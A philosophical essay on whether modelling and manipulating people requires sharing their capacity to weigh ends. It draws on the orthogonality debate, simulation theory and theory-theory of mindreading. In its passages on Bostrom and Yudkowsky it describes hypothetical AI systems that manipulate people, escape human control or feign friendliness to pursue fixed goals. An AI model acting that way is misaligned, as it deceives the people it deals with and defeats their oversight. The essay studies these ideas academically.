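# Whether modeling and manipulating people requires sharing their capacity to evaluate ends

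## The question and the argument it comes from

People constantly work out what others want, believe and feel, and use this to predict or change what those others will do. Philosophers and psychologists call this ability mindreading. Much of it involves following how people choose between ends, which are things wanted for their own sake. People make these choices by weighing what matters to them. This raises a question for the philosophy of mind, whether anyone, or anything, that predicts and steers such choices in depth must be able to do that weighing too, and a further question for moral philosophy, whether it must also care about the result. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have recently given both questions a practical side.

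Suppose Nora is an engineer at a firm that builds passenger lifts. She has found a fault in a brake that her own team approved, and her manager wants her to keep quiet about it. If she reports it, two colleagues who signed the test sheets will probably lose their jobs, and one of them covered for her through a bad year. If she doesn't, strangers will keep riding in lifts that might drop. She wants to stand by her colleagues and she wants the strangers to be safe, each for its own sake, and she knows of no rule for how much of one to give up for the other.

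If the manager only wants to guess whether Nora will report the fault, the firm's past may be enough. Engineers there seldom report anything, so she probably won't. But that guess is little help if the circumstances change. Suppose the fault turns out to be ten times rarer than she thought, or the colleague finds another job, or somebody offers to fix the brake quietly at the next service. Each piece of news makes Nora more or less inclined to report, and a manager who wants to choose which news reaches her has to know the direction and size of each effect. He may know this because he has had to weigh such things himself, or he may be able to learn it by observing Nora and people like her, much as a forecaster learns how storms behave.

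### Two notions of intelligence

Whether the job requires weighing ends matters little for a human manager, who can weigh them anyway, but it matters more if a machine takes his place. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, came close to this question while examining the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. They reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that humans could not control it. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. This thesis comes from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, whose examples include a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Together, the premises imply that a machine might have a goal that humans stand in the way of, and that nobody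 could stop it.

Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. To support the singularity claim, writers on AI risk describe superintelligence as human intelligence made far greater in nearly every domain. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, and they say it includes the human ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis relies on the narrower notion of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a fixed goal.

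The model behind instrumental intelligence comes from decision theory. An agent assigns each possible outcome o of an action a a utility u(o) and a probability p(o|a), then picks the action with the highest expected utility, EU(a) = Σ p(o|a)·u(o). A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and searches through more actions, but its utilities don't change. Nora is trying to decide how much her colleagues' jobs and the strangers' lives should count, and the formula can't help her with that because it takes the utilities as given. Müller and Cannon also point out that the theory prescribes how rational agents should choose. People often choose otherwise, so the theory is of little use for predicting what they will do.

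They think each premise is true on its own reading, but that the two together prove nothing because "intelligence" changes meaning between them. In the same way, "banks hold money" and "rivers have banks" don't prove that rivers hold money. The obvious repair is to use one meaning in both premises, and they try each meaning in turn. If both premises refer to general intelligence, a defender of the argument has to explain why a machine that surpasses people at everything would never reflect on a goal, drop it and act accordingly, as people sometimes do. Even a person brought up to count grains of sand could decide that it wasn't worth doing.

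If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the doubtful part is the claim of danger. Müller and Cannon make a remark at this point that bears on Nora's manager. They suggest that superhuman instrumental ability seems to need a picture of the world that includes "understanding agents, intentions, and ethical reflections on goals". They call this concern significant, but in the same sentence they grant, for argument's sake, that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible. They also mention, without pursuing it, the related puzzle that people fear such machines as superintelligent and yet too dumb for common sense.

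The objection they do develop concerns frames, the boundaries of a problem. A chess program can play superbly, but it is harmless because it represents nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would also have to take account of its power supply, its opponent's psychology and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps having to decide what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that could widen its frame as the general does could presumably widen it further to consider whether its own goal is good, and they see no principled place for the widening to stop.

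Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program, listing thoughts it could and could not have under the standard argument. It could think that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but not that stabbing the human would hurt her and should therefore be avoided. These examples bear on the undeveloped remark in ways that Müller and Cannon don't discuss. A bribe works only on somebody who would rather have the money than the game, so the program already needs to know something about how its opponent ranks her ends. The thought about stabbing combines a fact, that stabbing hurts, with a verdict, that one should therefore avoid it. Any program that had to anticipate human reactions would need the fact. Müller and Cannon treat the two as a single inaccessible thought, and they never ask whether a machine could have such facts in full detail without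 being able to reach such verdicts.

The question matters because a machine that had to overcome human opposition would need to outmaneuver people, and therefore to predict them. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter from Bostrom's 2014 book, lists social manipulation among the abilities particularly important to an AI trying to take control of the world, because it could help the AI escape human control and win support. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the argument for existential risk requires only instrumental intelligence. Even so, we still have to work out what instrumental intelligence includes when its targets are people.

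Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", which makes predicting people an instrumental skill. But the definition doesn't settle what that skill requires, and one of his defenses of the orthogonality thesis depends on the answer. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully comprehends them, a machine could have flawless instrumental rationality while lacking a faculty needed to fully comprehend them. If predicting people requires the same faculty, this defense fails for any machine that is good at predicting people. The thesis would then need other support, such as Bostrom's suggestion that sufficiently strong desires could move an agent to act regardless of what it came to believe.

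### What "sharing the capacity" can mean

The claim that the manager must share Nora's capacity to evaluate ends could mean three things, and Müller and Cannon's remark does not make clear which one they mean.

It could mean that he has to represent what Nora values. He needs the information that she cares about her colleagues' jobs and strangers' safety, and roughly how much, all of which a file could hold. A detached model is a predictive model in which Nora's values appear as facts about her, like her height, and play no part in the modeler's own goals.

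It could also have the more demanding meaning that he must be able to weigh ends himself. If loyalty conflicted with safety, he could reach a verdict. This ability is evaluative capacity in the strict sense. A man may have it and rarely use it, or use it and reach conclusions that Nora would find appalling.

Or it could mean that the verdict has to change what he himself is inclined to do. If he concluded that Nora ought to report the fault, he would become at least a little less willing to keep her quiet.

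These distinctions apply to a swindler who sells a retired couple stock in a nonexistent mine. He knows what it is to want security and to want to leave something to one's children. He has probably had to trade such things off in his own life, and he draws on that experience when he decides what to promise them. So he shares their capacity to weigh ends, but not their wish to keep their savings, and he may know that he ought to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the milder example of a chess player who imagines being in the opponent's place to work out the next move. One may call this empathy, but the word then implies neither sympathy nor benevolence.

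In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung answers Müller and Cannon by distinguishing weighing reasons from being moved by them. Dung argues that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but leaves open how intelligence relates to moral reasoning. A machine could give the best available answers about what it ought to do, write excellent ethics papers, and still want only paperclips. Müller and Cannon had considered a similar machine, with moral insight but no moral motivation, and asked whether it is possible. They cite the tradition, Kant's above all, in which really knowing that an act is right gives a person a motive to do it.

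How reassuring their remark is depends on what a machine must share with people to predict them. If a good enough representation of Nora's values lets a machine predict her, the remark gives no reason to doubt that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible. If the machine must be able to weigh ends, then any superintelligence skilled at manipulating people has some of what it would need to question its own goals. It might keep silencing Nora even after concluding that she should report the fault. Its skill at manipulation would come with restraint only if weighing ends also had to motivate it.

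These distinctions still arise in recent work. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that any realistic intelligence needs values. Without them, it would face the frame problem, in which the possibilities to consider multiply beyond what any physical computer could evaluate. Heylighen argues that large language models (AI systems that learn statistical patterns from text) avoid this problem because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text, and can therefore focus on what is relevant. Yet Heylighen also holds that they have no autonomous goals and no drive of their own. That position is hard to state without distinguishing between having values to reason with and being moved by them.

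### Predicting, explaining and influencing

The manager's task also needs to be divided into parts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steve wants a banana and believes that there are none left at home but some at the grocery store. Anyone who attributes that desire and belief to him can explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is going, and arrange to meet him there or prepare a surprise party while he is away.

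Explaining an action can be separated from predicting it, as Nora's case shows. Once she has reported the fault, anybody can say that safety mattered more to her than loyalty, including people who had no idea beforehand what she would do. The firm's record of silence might predict her choice quite well without explaining anything about her. Many theorists have nonetheless assumed that explanation and prediction are one operation run in two directions, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) also records dissent.

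Influence is different again, and its tactics vary in how much knowledge of the person they require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that Irving might use to get Tonya to do what he wants. He can nag her, threaten to withdraw his friendship, make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, or fix her attention on something she fears and heighten the fear. Nora's manager could try any of these. He needs to know almost nothing about Nora to nag her, but he has to know a good deal about her to find the particular fear that will outweigh her concern for strangers.

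Philosophers disagree about what unites such tactics. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, with some accounts treating it as trickery and others as pressure short of force. Both kinds of account fit a broad definition of manipulation as steering what someone believes, wants or does by means that bypass or exploit their judgment.

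Some influence also works long before a person faces a particular choice. One group of philosophers holds that everyday psychology serves mainly to mold people through imitation, teaching and pressure to conform, which makes them easier to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as "mindshaping." A firm that has spent years training its engineers to settle things within the team has less need to understand Nora.

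### Two theories of mindreading and four views

Two theories dominate the debate about how people read minds. Simulation theory holds that they do it mainly by running their own mental processes on the other person's situation. On this view, the manager imagines being in Nora's position, uses his own decision-making to reach a choice, and attributes that choice to her. Theory-theory holds that people apply a body of knowledge, often tacit, about how beliefs, desires and actions are related. The manager would then reason about Nora using a theory, as he does about other things he cannot observe directly. Some researchers combine the two.

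Simulation theory and theory-theory are both theories about human beings. Even if every human manager simulates, we would need a further argument to show that a machine must. Theory-theory could also be true without any body of knowledge covering every choice a person might face, including choices new to her.

This discussion leads to four views of what the manager, or a machine in his place, would need. On the view closest to simulation theory, predicting a choice like Nora's means making it in imagination, so the predictor must itself be able to evaluate ends. On an opposing view, people can be modeled like any other system, and the modeler can enter Nora's values as data without weighing any ends.

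Another view, common among defenders of the orthogonality thesis, is that one can weigh another person's ends without being moved by them. People who hold this view can accept that prediction takes real weighing, as long as the weighing doesn't have to change what the predictor wants. The last view is that influencing a person doesn't require any grasp of their ends. In that case, the manager may never have to predict Nora's choice, as long as nagging or a long enough delay keeps her silent.

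## The view that predicting a choice means making it in imagination

Simulation theory took its modern form in 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently argued that people can read other minds without a theory of the mind because they can use their own minds. On this view, we don't need to store information about what makes people tick because, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "we just do the ticking for them." Alvin Goldman soon became the theory's most prominent defender. Gordon traces the idea back to what David Hume and Adam Smith wrote about sympathy.

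Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, two persistent critics of simulation theory, compared it and theory-theory to different ways of predicting how an aircraft will behave in a gale: building a model and watching what the wind does to it, or calculating the result from aerodynamics. According to theory-theory, Nora's manager does the calculation without being aware of it. In simulation theory he serves as the model, so he needn't know how people make decisions as long as he makes his own in much the same way as Nora does.

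Psychologists can test whether people predict choices by making them in imagination. The view at issue makes the stronger claim that no person or machine could predict a choice like Nora's in depth any other way.

### Goldman's and Gordon's accounts

Suppose Frank is standing outside a café. He wants a beer, believes he can buy one inside, and decides to go in. Someone at home who isn't thirsty can imagine having the same desire and belief, and use his ordinary decision-making to reach a decision from them. He will decide to go in, but he won't act on the decision. Simulation theorists call this running his decision-making "offline."

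Goldman divides mindreading of this kind into three stages. First, the manager pretends to have Nora's beliefs about the brake and her conflicting desires, and uses his own decision-making to reach a pretend decision, say to report the fault. He then introspects, noticing the state he has produced and classifying it as a decision. Goldman thinks of introspection as something like an inner sense that detects the type of a mental state from its neural properties. Finally, the manager attributes the decision to Nora by judging that she will report the fault. For Goldman, only this last judgment is mindreading proper, but all the weighing of loyalty against safety happens in the first stage.

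Gordon thinks the manager can imagine being Nora in her situation, not just imagine himself in it. In his imagination, "I" then refers to her, much as an actor's "I" on stage refers to the character. Once he has made this shift, he is already representing her state of mind, without having to classify anything or form a judgment about her.

The manager can also say what Nora believes without looking inward. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people answer the question "Do I believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield?" by thinking about the two cities. Gordon calls this the ascent routine. To find out whether Nora believes the brake is dangerous, his manager asks, as Nora, whether it is dangerous.

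Peter Carruthers, a theory-theorist, objects that this may work for beliefs but that it's hard to see how it could reveal anyone's goals, decisions or fears. The objection matters in Nora's case because her choice depends on what she wants. The natural way to extend the routine would be to ask a question about value, such as whether, from her point of view, the strangers' safety is worth a colleague's job. If Gordon's account extends to ends in this way, a predictor has to answer an evaluative question whenever he wants to know what someone wants.

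Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, complain that Gordon never explains what "imaginative identification" is. If it means conscious imagery, people plainly often predict each other without it, and if it means some special mental act, Gordon needs to describe that act. The experience of imagining oneself in someone else's place also proves little. Gordon counts it in his favor that chess players report picturing the board from the opponent's side. But Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, point out that most people who want to know how many windows their house has will imagine walking through the rooms and counting. In doing so, they consult stored knowledge of the house.

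Simulation also needn't end in a decision. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people usually have only vague expectations of each other, finding some actions unsurprising and others very surprising. A predictor could form such expectations by adjusting his imagination until some options look attractive and others don't. The manager might have no idea whether Nora will report the fault and still be sure that she won't blackmail her colleagues over it. Even this kind of simulation involves evaluation, because he draws on his own sense of what is attractive.

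### What counts as simulating

Simulation theorists disagree about what makes one mental state a simulation of another, and the answer determines how much the necessity claim requires of a predictor. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana while a friend in another room pictures one. On Goldman's definition, the friend's image simulates Lisa's experience because it resembles that experience in significant respects and because one function of visual images is to resemble visual experiences. Resemblance is symmetrical, so without the condition about function, Lisa's experience would also simulate her friend's image.

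Susan Hurley argued that this definition is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with Rosanna the Super-Reasoner, who also pictures a yellow banana, but by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of how vision works. Her image resembles Lisa's experience as closely as the friend's does. Under Goldman's definition, she is therefore a simulator, although she has done what theory-theorists say people do.

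Hurley instead counts a state as a simulation only if it comes from reusing the kind of mechanism that produced the original, which rules Rosanna out. Lisa uses her visual system for its primary job, seeing, and her friend reuses the same kind of system to form a picture. Goldman replied that reuse alone is not enough. Someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana has reused the right mechanism but is hardly simulating Lisa. The encyclopedia's working definition therefore requires both resemblance and reuse.

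Now suppose Rosanna has a superb theory of how people with divided loyalties make up their minds, and uses it to reason her way to a replica of Nora's decision. If resemblance is enough for simulation, she has simulated Nora, and the claim that prediction requires simulation doesn't restrict how a predictor works. If simulation means reuse, the claim does restrict it, because the predictor must have decision-making of Nora's kind and use it. But then Rosanna is a counterexample, unless there couldn't be anyone like her. (Daniel Dennett suspected that people who claim to simulate are all really doing what Rosanna does.) A defender of the necessity claim therefore needs a reason to think that nobody could have a theory like Rosanna's about choices between ends.

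Heal raised another difficulty about reuse. If the mind had separate mechanisms for real and imagined decisions, both working on exactly the same principles, imagining Frank's choice would reuse nothing, though Heal thinks it would still be a simulation. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft answer that a single mechanism is more economical, and that people's real beliefs and desires evidently do affect the decisions they imagine. That may settle the matter for human minds, but an engineer could build a machine with one part that weighs human ends as people do and another that makes the machine's own decisions on quite different principles. Such a machine would have evaluative capacity but never use it to make its own decisions.

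### Why prediction might require it

Even a prediction that looks like a simple application of a rule may depend on simulation to catch exceptions. If little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and he has just found one, anybody can infer that he is happy without imagining being Jimmy. But the rule holds only other things being equal, and people easily notice when they aren't. Jimmy probably won't be happy if the dollar fell out of his sister's pocket and she is crying over it, or if he finds it while looking for his lost dog. One could add these exceptions to the rule, but they have exceptions of their own (perhaps he can't stand his sister), and it's hard to believe that anyone knows the whole list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we catch the exceptions by putting ourselves in Jimmy's situation and using common sense.

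This argument from relevance is stronger because people can say so little about what matters to them. In Heylighen's example, someone buying something in a shop may care about price, safety, beauty, reliability, bulk, the effort of getting it home and supporting the seller. Even if the list stopped at twenty-four criteria, nobody could say exactly how much weight each should have, or whether the weights simply add up. Heylighen also thinks that people are unaware of most of the values they rely on. A predictor seems to need a list of these values and their weights, which nobody can write, unless he has his own sense of what matters.

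The psychologist Paul Harris drew a parallel with language. English speakers should be very good at predicting which sentences other speakers will call ungrammatical, and the obvious explanation is that they read each sentence and notice how it sounds to them. It would be odd if they kept a second grammar just for predicting other people's judgments. Stich and Nichols accept this, but they point out that it explains only how we work out what others believe. Simulation theory and theory-theory still disagree about how we predict an action from someone's beliefs and desires. In Nora's case, though, much of the difficulty is in predicting her judgment, because once the manager knows which consideration she finds weightier, he has little left to predict.

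Heal calls thinking about the same subject matter as another person "co-cognition," and holds that it is true a priori that thinking about others' thoughts requires this, at least in the "usual and central cases." The argument doesn't depend on how many exceptions there are. *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (Stich and Nichols 1997) gives an example that suits Heal's claim. If you want to predict what a colleague will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789, the obvious method is to add them yourself, which requires some arithmetic but hardly any psychology. Heal's explanation is that a minimally rational person's thoughts follow the connections between things, so anyone who wants to follow those thoughts should follow the same connections.

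Heal also limits the claim to rational steps between mental states that are about something. If you want sushi and believe that you can order it by calling Yama Sushi, someone else can predict the call by thinking the matter through as you would. They can't predict how a drug will change your mood in the same way, because the drug doesn't change it by giving you reasons. They need information about what the drug does to people, and Heal accepts that this kind of prediction relies on theory.

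The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked what it takes to attribute thoughts to anyone. Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, summarize his principle of charity and how it changed. In his early papers, an interpreter had to assume that most of a person's beliefs were true, and in later ones, that most were true in the interpreter's own view. The reasoning is that an interpreter who finds almost nothing but error has more reason to doubt his interpretation than the other person's sanity.

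The same reasoning applies to ends. If the manager decides that Nora most wants to protect her colleagues, and that she will therefore accuse them of something they didn't do, he should suspect that he has misread her. Saying that she has an end means expecting it to count in favor of some actions and against others, and he has to rely on his own standards to tell which. The standards needn't be correct. Nichols and Stich point out that two believers in the same thoroughly false religion can follow each other's reasoning, which suggests that sharing the standards is what matters.

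When the manager hears that Nora's colleague has found another job, he expects Nora to be readier to report the fault, until he remembers that the new employer is still waiting for a reference. He can see that this matters without consulting a rule. To predict how she will respond to the news that the fault is ten times rarer, he has to think about the fault itself and weigh how much a smaller danger to strangers should count against a friend's livelihood. He can credit her with caring about the strangers only because he sees their danger as a reason to speak up. But if she had just started taking sleeping pills, he couldn't predict their effect on her nerve this way.

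### The lottery tickets

If people predict each other by simulation, they shouldn't need to know much psychology. A manager who gives his own decision-making the right pretend beliefs and desires should arrive at Nora's decision, including any quirk in it that psychologists haven't discovered, because his decision-making has the same quirk. If he relies on a theory, he will go wrong wherever the theory has a gap. Stich and Nichols used this difference to test whether people simulate. They looked for quirks that surprise people, to see whether people could still predict them.

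Clark and Wohl (2021) describe a study that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975. Langer offered office workers lottery tickets for $1, in the form of cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own card. The experimenter handed cards to another twenty-six, matching each of them to somebody who had chosen. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and asked people to name a price. The choosers wanted over $8 on average and the others wanted about $2, although every ticket was equally likely to win. Ten of the choosers and five of the others said at first that they wouldn't sell.

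Nichols, Stich and the psychologist Alan Leslie ran a version of the experiment, reported in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (1995), and again found a difference in prices. They then tested whether onlookers could predict it. The onlookers watched a videotape of a participant getting a ticket, answering some grammar questions to fill the time, and writing down a selling price. In one version the participant chose the ticket, and in the other the experimenter handed it over. When asked to predict the price, onlookers who had seen the participant choose did not give a higher figure than those who had seen the other version.

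A simulation theorist can reply that the onlookers simulated properly but started from the wrong inputs. The psychologist Anton Kühberger and colleagues failed to reproduce Langer's result in four experiments, and they suspected that it depended on a complicated mix of factors, including numbers that happened to anchor people's prices, how personal the dealings with the experimenter were, and what people did while they waited. An onlooker who missed one of these would get the price wrong even if he simulated perfectly. Nichols and colleagues answer that the tape showed all of these factors. They add that the onlookers had at least as much to go on as people do in everyday life, such as when a driver guesses whether another driver will let him merge. If simulation fails under such conditions, it can't explain why everyday predictions succeed so often.

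They also cited a study by Loewenstein and Adler that makes the reply about inputs harder to sustain. Students examined a mug with their university's logo on it. About half of them then imagined owning the mug and predicted how much money they would want in exchange for it. Soon afterwards, all the students received a mug and a real chance to trade it for money. In one group, the students who made predictions expected to want $3.73 on average but wanted $5.40, and those who made no prediction wanted $6.46. This is an instance of the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. The students were predicting their own behavior, so a difference between two minds can't explain the error, and owning a mug is easy to imagine.

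Heal agrees that wrong inputs probably don't explain results like these, and suggests instead that pretend beliefs and desires have only the rational effects of real ones. Owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so if owning it makes me want more money for it, that effect isn't rational, and on Heal's account imagination won't reproduce it.

Stich and Nichols object that Heal never says what counts as rational. They cite a study by Kahneman and Tversky in which two travelers share a car to the airport and both arrive half an hour late. Mr. Crane's flight left on time, but Mr. Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes ago. Of the people asked, 96 percent said Mr. Tees was more upset. It's hard to see why his reaction is any more rational than getting attached to a mug, even though people predict only his reaction. Stich and Nichols suspect that Heal calls a reaction rational when people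 can predict it, in which case no result could count against the theory.

Stich and Nichols think half of Heal's proposal is right. Some of the mechanisms behind real choices may respond to pretend inputs while others don't, and only experiments can show which. They admit that this weakens their own argument, because simulation theorists who accept such a restriction can explain people's mispredictions as well as theory-theorists can. The experiments with lottery tickets and mugs then no longer favor either side. Stich and Nichols suggest looking instead at whether people who lose the ability to make certain decisions also lose the ability to predict them.

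Later work has made the lottery result more doubtful. Langer explained the difference in prices as an "illusion of control," in which people who choose a ticket feel more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, report 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and conclude that choosing among equivalent options doesn't cause this illusion. In one experiment, people with 50 cents to bet on a number staked 21 cents on average, whether or not they had picked the number themselves.

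Klusowski and colleagues suggest more ordinary reasons why Langer's choosers might have asked for more money for their tickets. They may have liked the player on the card, or they may have expected to regret selling a ticket they had picked if it then won. Imagination ought to be good at anticipating such regret, since people easily predict how Mr. Tees would feel. If regret was the reason, the onlookers' failure is a problem for simulation theory. It is less of a problem if the reason was fondness for the player, which someone watching a stranger on tape might easily miss. Because the choosers' reasons are uncertain, the case against simulation theory rests mostly on the mug study, which found that people misjudged their own price for a mug by $1.67. Simulation theorists expect some errors, particularly when people carry too much of their own state of mind into the imagined one. Neither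 study asked anyone to predict a choice between ends that mattered much to the person choosing.

### From human beings to any predictor

Some of the arguments for simulation theory don't extend to machines. A popular one is that simulation requires little extra machinery, because people already need a decision-making system for their own choices and can use it to predict other people's. Stich and Nichols reply that theory-theory can also reuse some existing machinery, because people already need a way of applying theories to predict physical objects, which they can't predict by simulation. *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025) gives a newer version of the argument, in which the brain saves effort by reusing its own action-planning system to work out what other people are trying to do. Whichever side is right, these arguments concern systems that people already have, and a machine that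 doesn't make decisions the way people do has no such decision-making system to reuse.

The argument from relevance applies more widely, but it doesn't establish necessity either. It gives good reason to think that nobody could write down everything that bears on whether Jimmy is happy. But a machine might learn these things from examples without its own sense of what matters. Heylighen's point that language models absorb human values from text leaves open whether they have learned to weigh ends or only what people tend to decide when they weigh them.

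Heal's claim is meant to be a priori, so it might seem to apply to machines too. Nichols and Stich argue that it is either false or something nobody disputes. They imagine an atheist, Jack, who knows nothing about Pam's New Age religion. Jack hears that Pam believes Sam's "kong" has been "debinating" Sam from a hostile "bekong," but he has no idea whether she also believes Sam will lose his "Clear." Once he learns enough of her other beliefs about kongs and bekongs, he can work out the answer, even though the words still mean nothing to him.

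In a second example, even the logical connectives are unfamiliar to Jack. He knows only that when members of a related sect believe something of the form "p blip q" for more than three days, they come to believe "blap q," and he can predict their beliefs from that. So prediction is possible without co-cognition. If Heal means only that people rely on co-cognition constantly and could hardly manage without it, Nichols and Stich agree.

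Jack can do this because somebody has given him rules that cover the case. Nobody has such rules for Nora, and the argument from relevance suggests why they would be so hard to write. The example therefore shows that one can predict people without understanding them, but not that one could predict a choice like hers that way.

Only Davidson's argument tries to cover other predictors as well as human beings, since it doesn't depend on how human minds happen to work. It holds that anything that attributes ends to Nora has to use standards of its own to find her mostly reasonable. A follower of Davidson could say that Jack learned only which sentences the sect's members go on to accept, and not what they believe. But the manager wants Nora to keep quiet, and knowing which news leads to which behavior might be enough for that. If so, Davidson's argument is about what it takes to understand Nora,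 and a predictor might not need to understand her.

Anyone who still defends the necessity claim would have to say that a case like Nora's has too many exceptions for anything to predict her well without understanding her. That might be true, but it is a claim about what machines can learn, and Davidson's argument gives no reason to believe it.

Even if the necessity claim were true, it would show only that a predictor must be able to weigh ends, not that it must be motivated by the result. Someone who imagines Frank's thirst and decides, in imagination, to go into the café doesn't actually go there, and simulation theory depends on this. When the manager imagines Nora's choice and concludes that she ought to report the fault, he can expect her to report it. As long as he can keep that conclusion from changing his own goals, he can use it to decide which piece of news to bring her next.

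## The view that people can be modelled like any other system

Theory-theorists credit Nora's manager with knowing laws that connect what people perceive, believe and want with what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. According to the law of sight, other things being equal, someone with working eyes who looks at an object in front of her in good conditions will see it. According to the law of the practical syllogism, other things being equal, someone who wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about will decide to take that action. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, similarly describes everyday mindreading as taking people to be doing what they believe will get them what they want.

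The practical syllogism gives two conflicting predictions about Nora. She wants the strangers to be safe and believes that reporting the fault will protect them, so she will report it. She also wants her colleagues to keep their jobs and believes that silence will protect them, so she will keep silent. The phrase "other things being equal" prevents the law from producing a contradiction, but it leaves the manager with no prediction. He needs to know how strongly she wants each thing. Some theory-theorists, such as Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith, think of everyday psychology as a set of adjustable models instead of a fixed list of laws, and such a model can include degrees of desire.

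### Where the theory comes from

Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman hold that children build their theory of the mind the way scientists build theories, by collecting evidence, proposing explanations and revising the ones that fail. Much of the debate about this concerns the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, a puppet called Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves the room, and another puppet moves it. Three-year-olds often expect Sally to look where the toy is now, while most children from about four expect her to look where she left it. Wellman argues that the answers change because children around this age replace a theory in which minds simply copy the world with one in which minds can misrepresent it.

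Nativists such as Peter Carruthers, Brian Scholl and Alan Leslie think much of the theory is innate. They place it in a module, a part of the mind that specializes in working out mental states and matures as the child grows. Leslie thinks three-year-olds already have the concept of belief, and fail the task because they can't yet suppress their own knowledge of where the toy is. Later experiments gave nativists some support. Babies of 15 months looked longer when an actor reached for a toy in a place where she had no reason to think it was.

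The dispute matters less for machines than one might expect. If children can learn a theory of people by watching them and using a general learning method, a machine with a similar method and enough evidence could presumably do so too. If the theory is innate, a machine would have to get it some other way, but it would still be getting information. Neither account requires a child to weigh Sally's ends to predict what she will do. At around two, well before they pass the false-belief task, children already seem to represent other people's ends, since they are sensitive to the fact that different people want different things.

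### Another mind as a hypothesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, accepts that people understand other minds by simulating them, but denies that an AI would have to. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), he argues that people simulate because they have no better option. A brain is so complex that anyone who tried to understand it as we understand gravity or a car, by observing it and building a theory from scratch, would die before finding a good hypothesis. But everyone has a brain that works much like other people's, so we can force it into a state similar to theirs and see what it does. He calls this empathy, and distinguishes it from sympathy, which is hurting when somebody else hurts.

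An AI could use some of its computing power to model a person separately, perhaps with different algorithms from its own. It would have no reason to put its own mind into a human state. To such a system, another mind is "a hypothesis like any other hypothesis, just a little bigger." Yudkowsky imagines a machine that wants only paperclips and isn't yet strong enough to ignore people. It would predict how they respond to stimuli and do whatever made them well disposed toward it, which might include displaying a smile. He suggests that the machine would see a person as something like a woodsaw with levers. The saw has an internal state, so one has to pull the levers in the right order, but there is nothing else to understand about it.

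The essay doesn't show that an AI could find the right hypothesis. Its argument that human beings couldn't find it is also hard to reconcile with Gopnik and Wellman's view that every child constructs a theory of mind in a few years, although that theory is much cruder than a model of a brain. But the conclusion about AI doesn't depend on that argument, since it requires only that some system can learn or search well enough to find a model that no human being could work out.

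Yudkowsky also fails to distinguish two methods an AI might use, treating both as alternatives to empathy. The AI might build a separate mind that works like Nora's, in which case something inside the AI would weigh loyalty against safety, even if the result had no effect on the AI's own plans. Or it might predict her choices with a model that does no such weighing.

### Inferring goals from actions

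Cognitive scientists had already written down small hypotheses of this kind. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from the ordinary problem of planning, which is to work out what to do given a goal and a situation. Someone who watches another person act has the opposite problem of working out the goal from the actions. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

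P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) · P(goal | situation)

The last term is how likely the goal seemed before the person acted. The term before it is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. To calculate it, Baker and colleagues assume that people usually, but not always, choose the actions that serve their goals best. A number β sets how reliably they do so. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best action more consistently.

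The observer then predicts the person's next action by working out what the person would do under each possible goal and averaging the results, giving more weight to goals that the person's past actions have made more probable.

To compare this procedure with human judgment, the researchers showed people animations of dots moving through simple mazes and told them that the dots were intelligent aliens. In one experiment, a wall stood between the alien and a possible goal. People thought an alien that went around the wall was less likely to be heading for that goal when the wall had a gap than when it was solid, since an alien with that goal would have taken the shortcut. The model's probabilities changed in the same way.

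In another experiment, people watched an alien make up to four trips, which in some cases all ran through the same out-of-the-way spot, and then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. A model that allowed for stops along the way matched their predictions with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), the same three researchers had already used the approach to predict what an agent would do when its surroundings changed.

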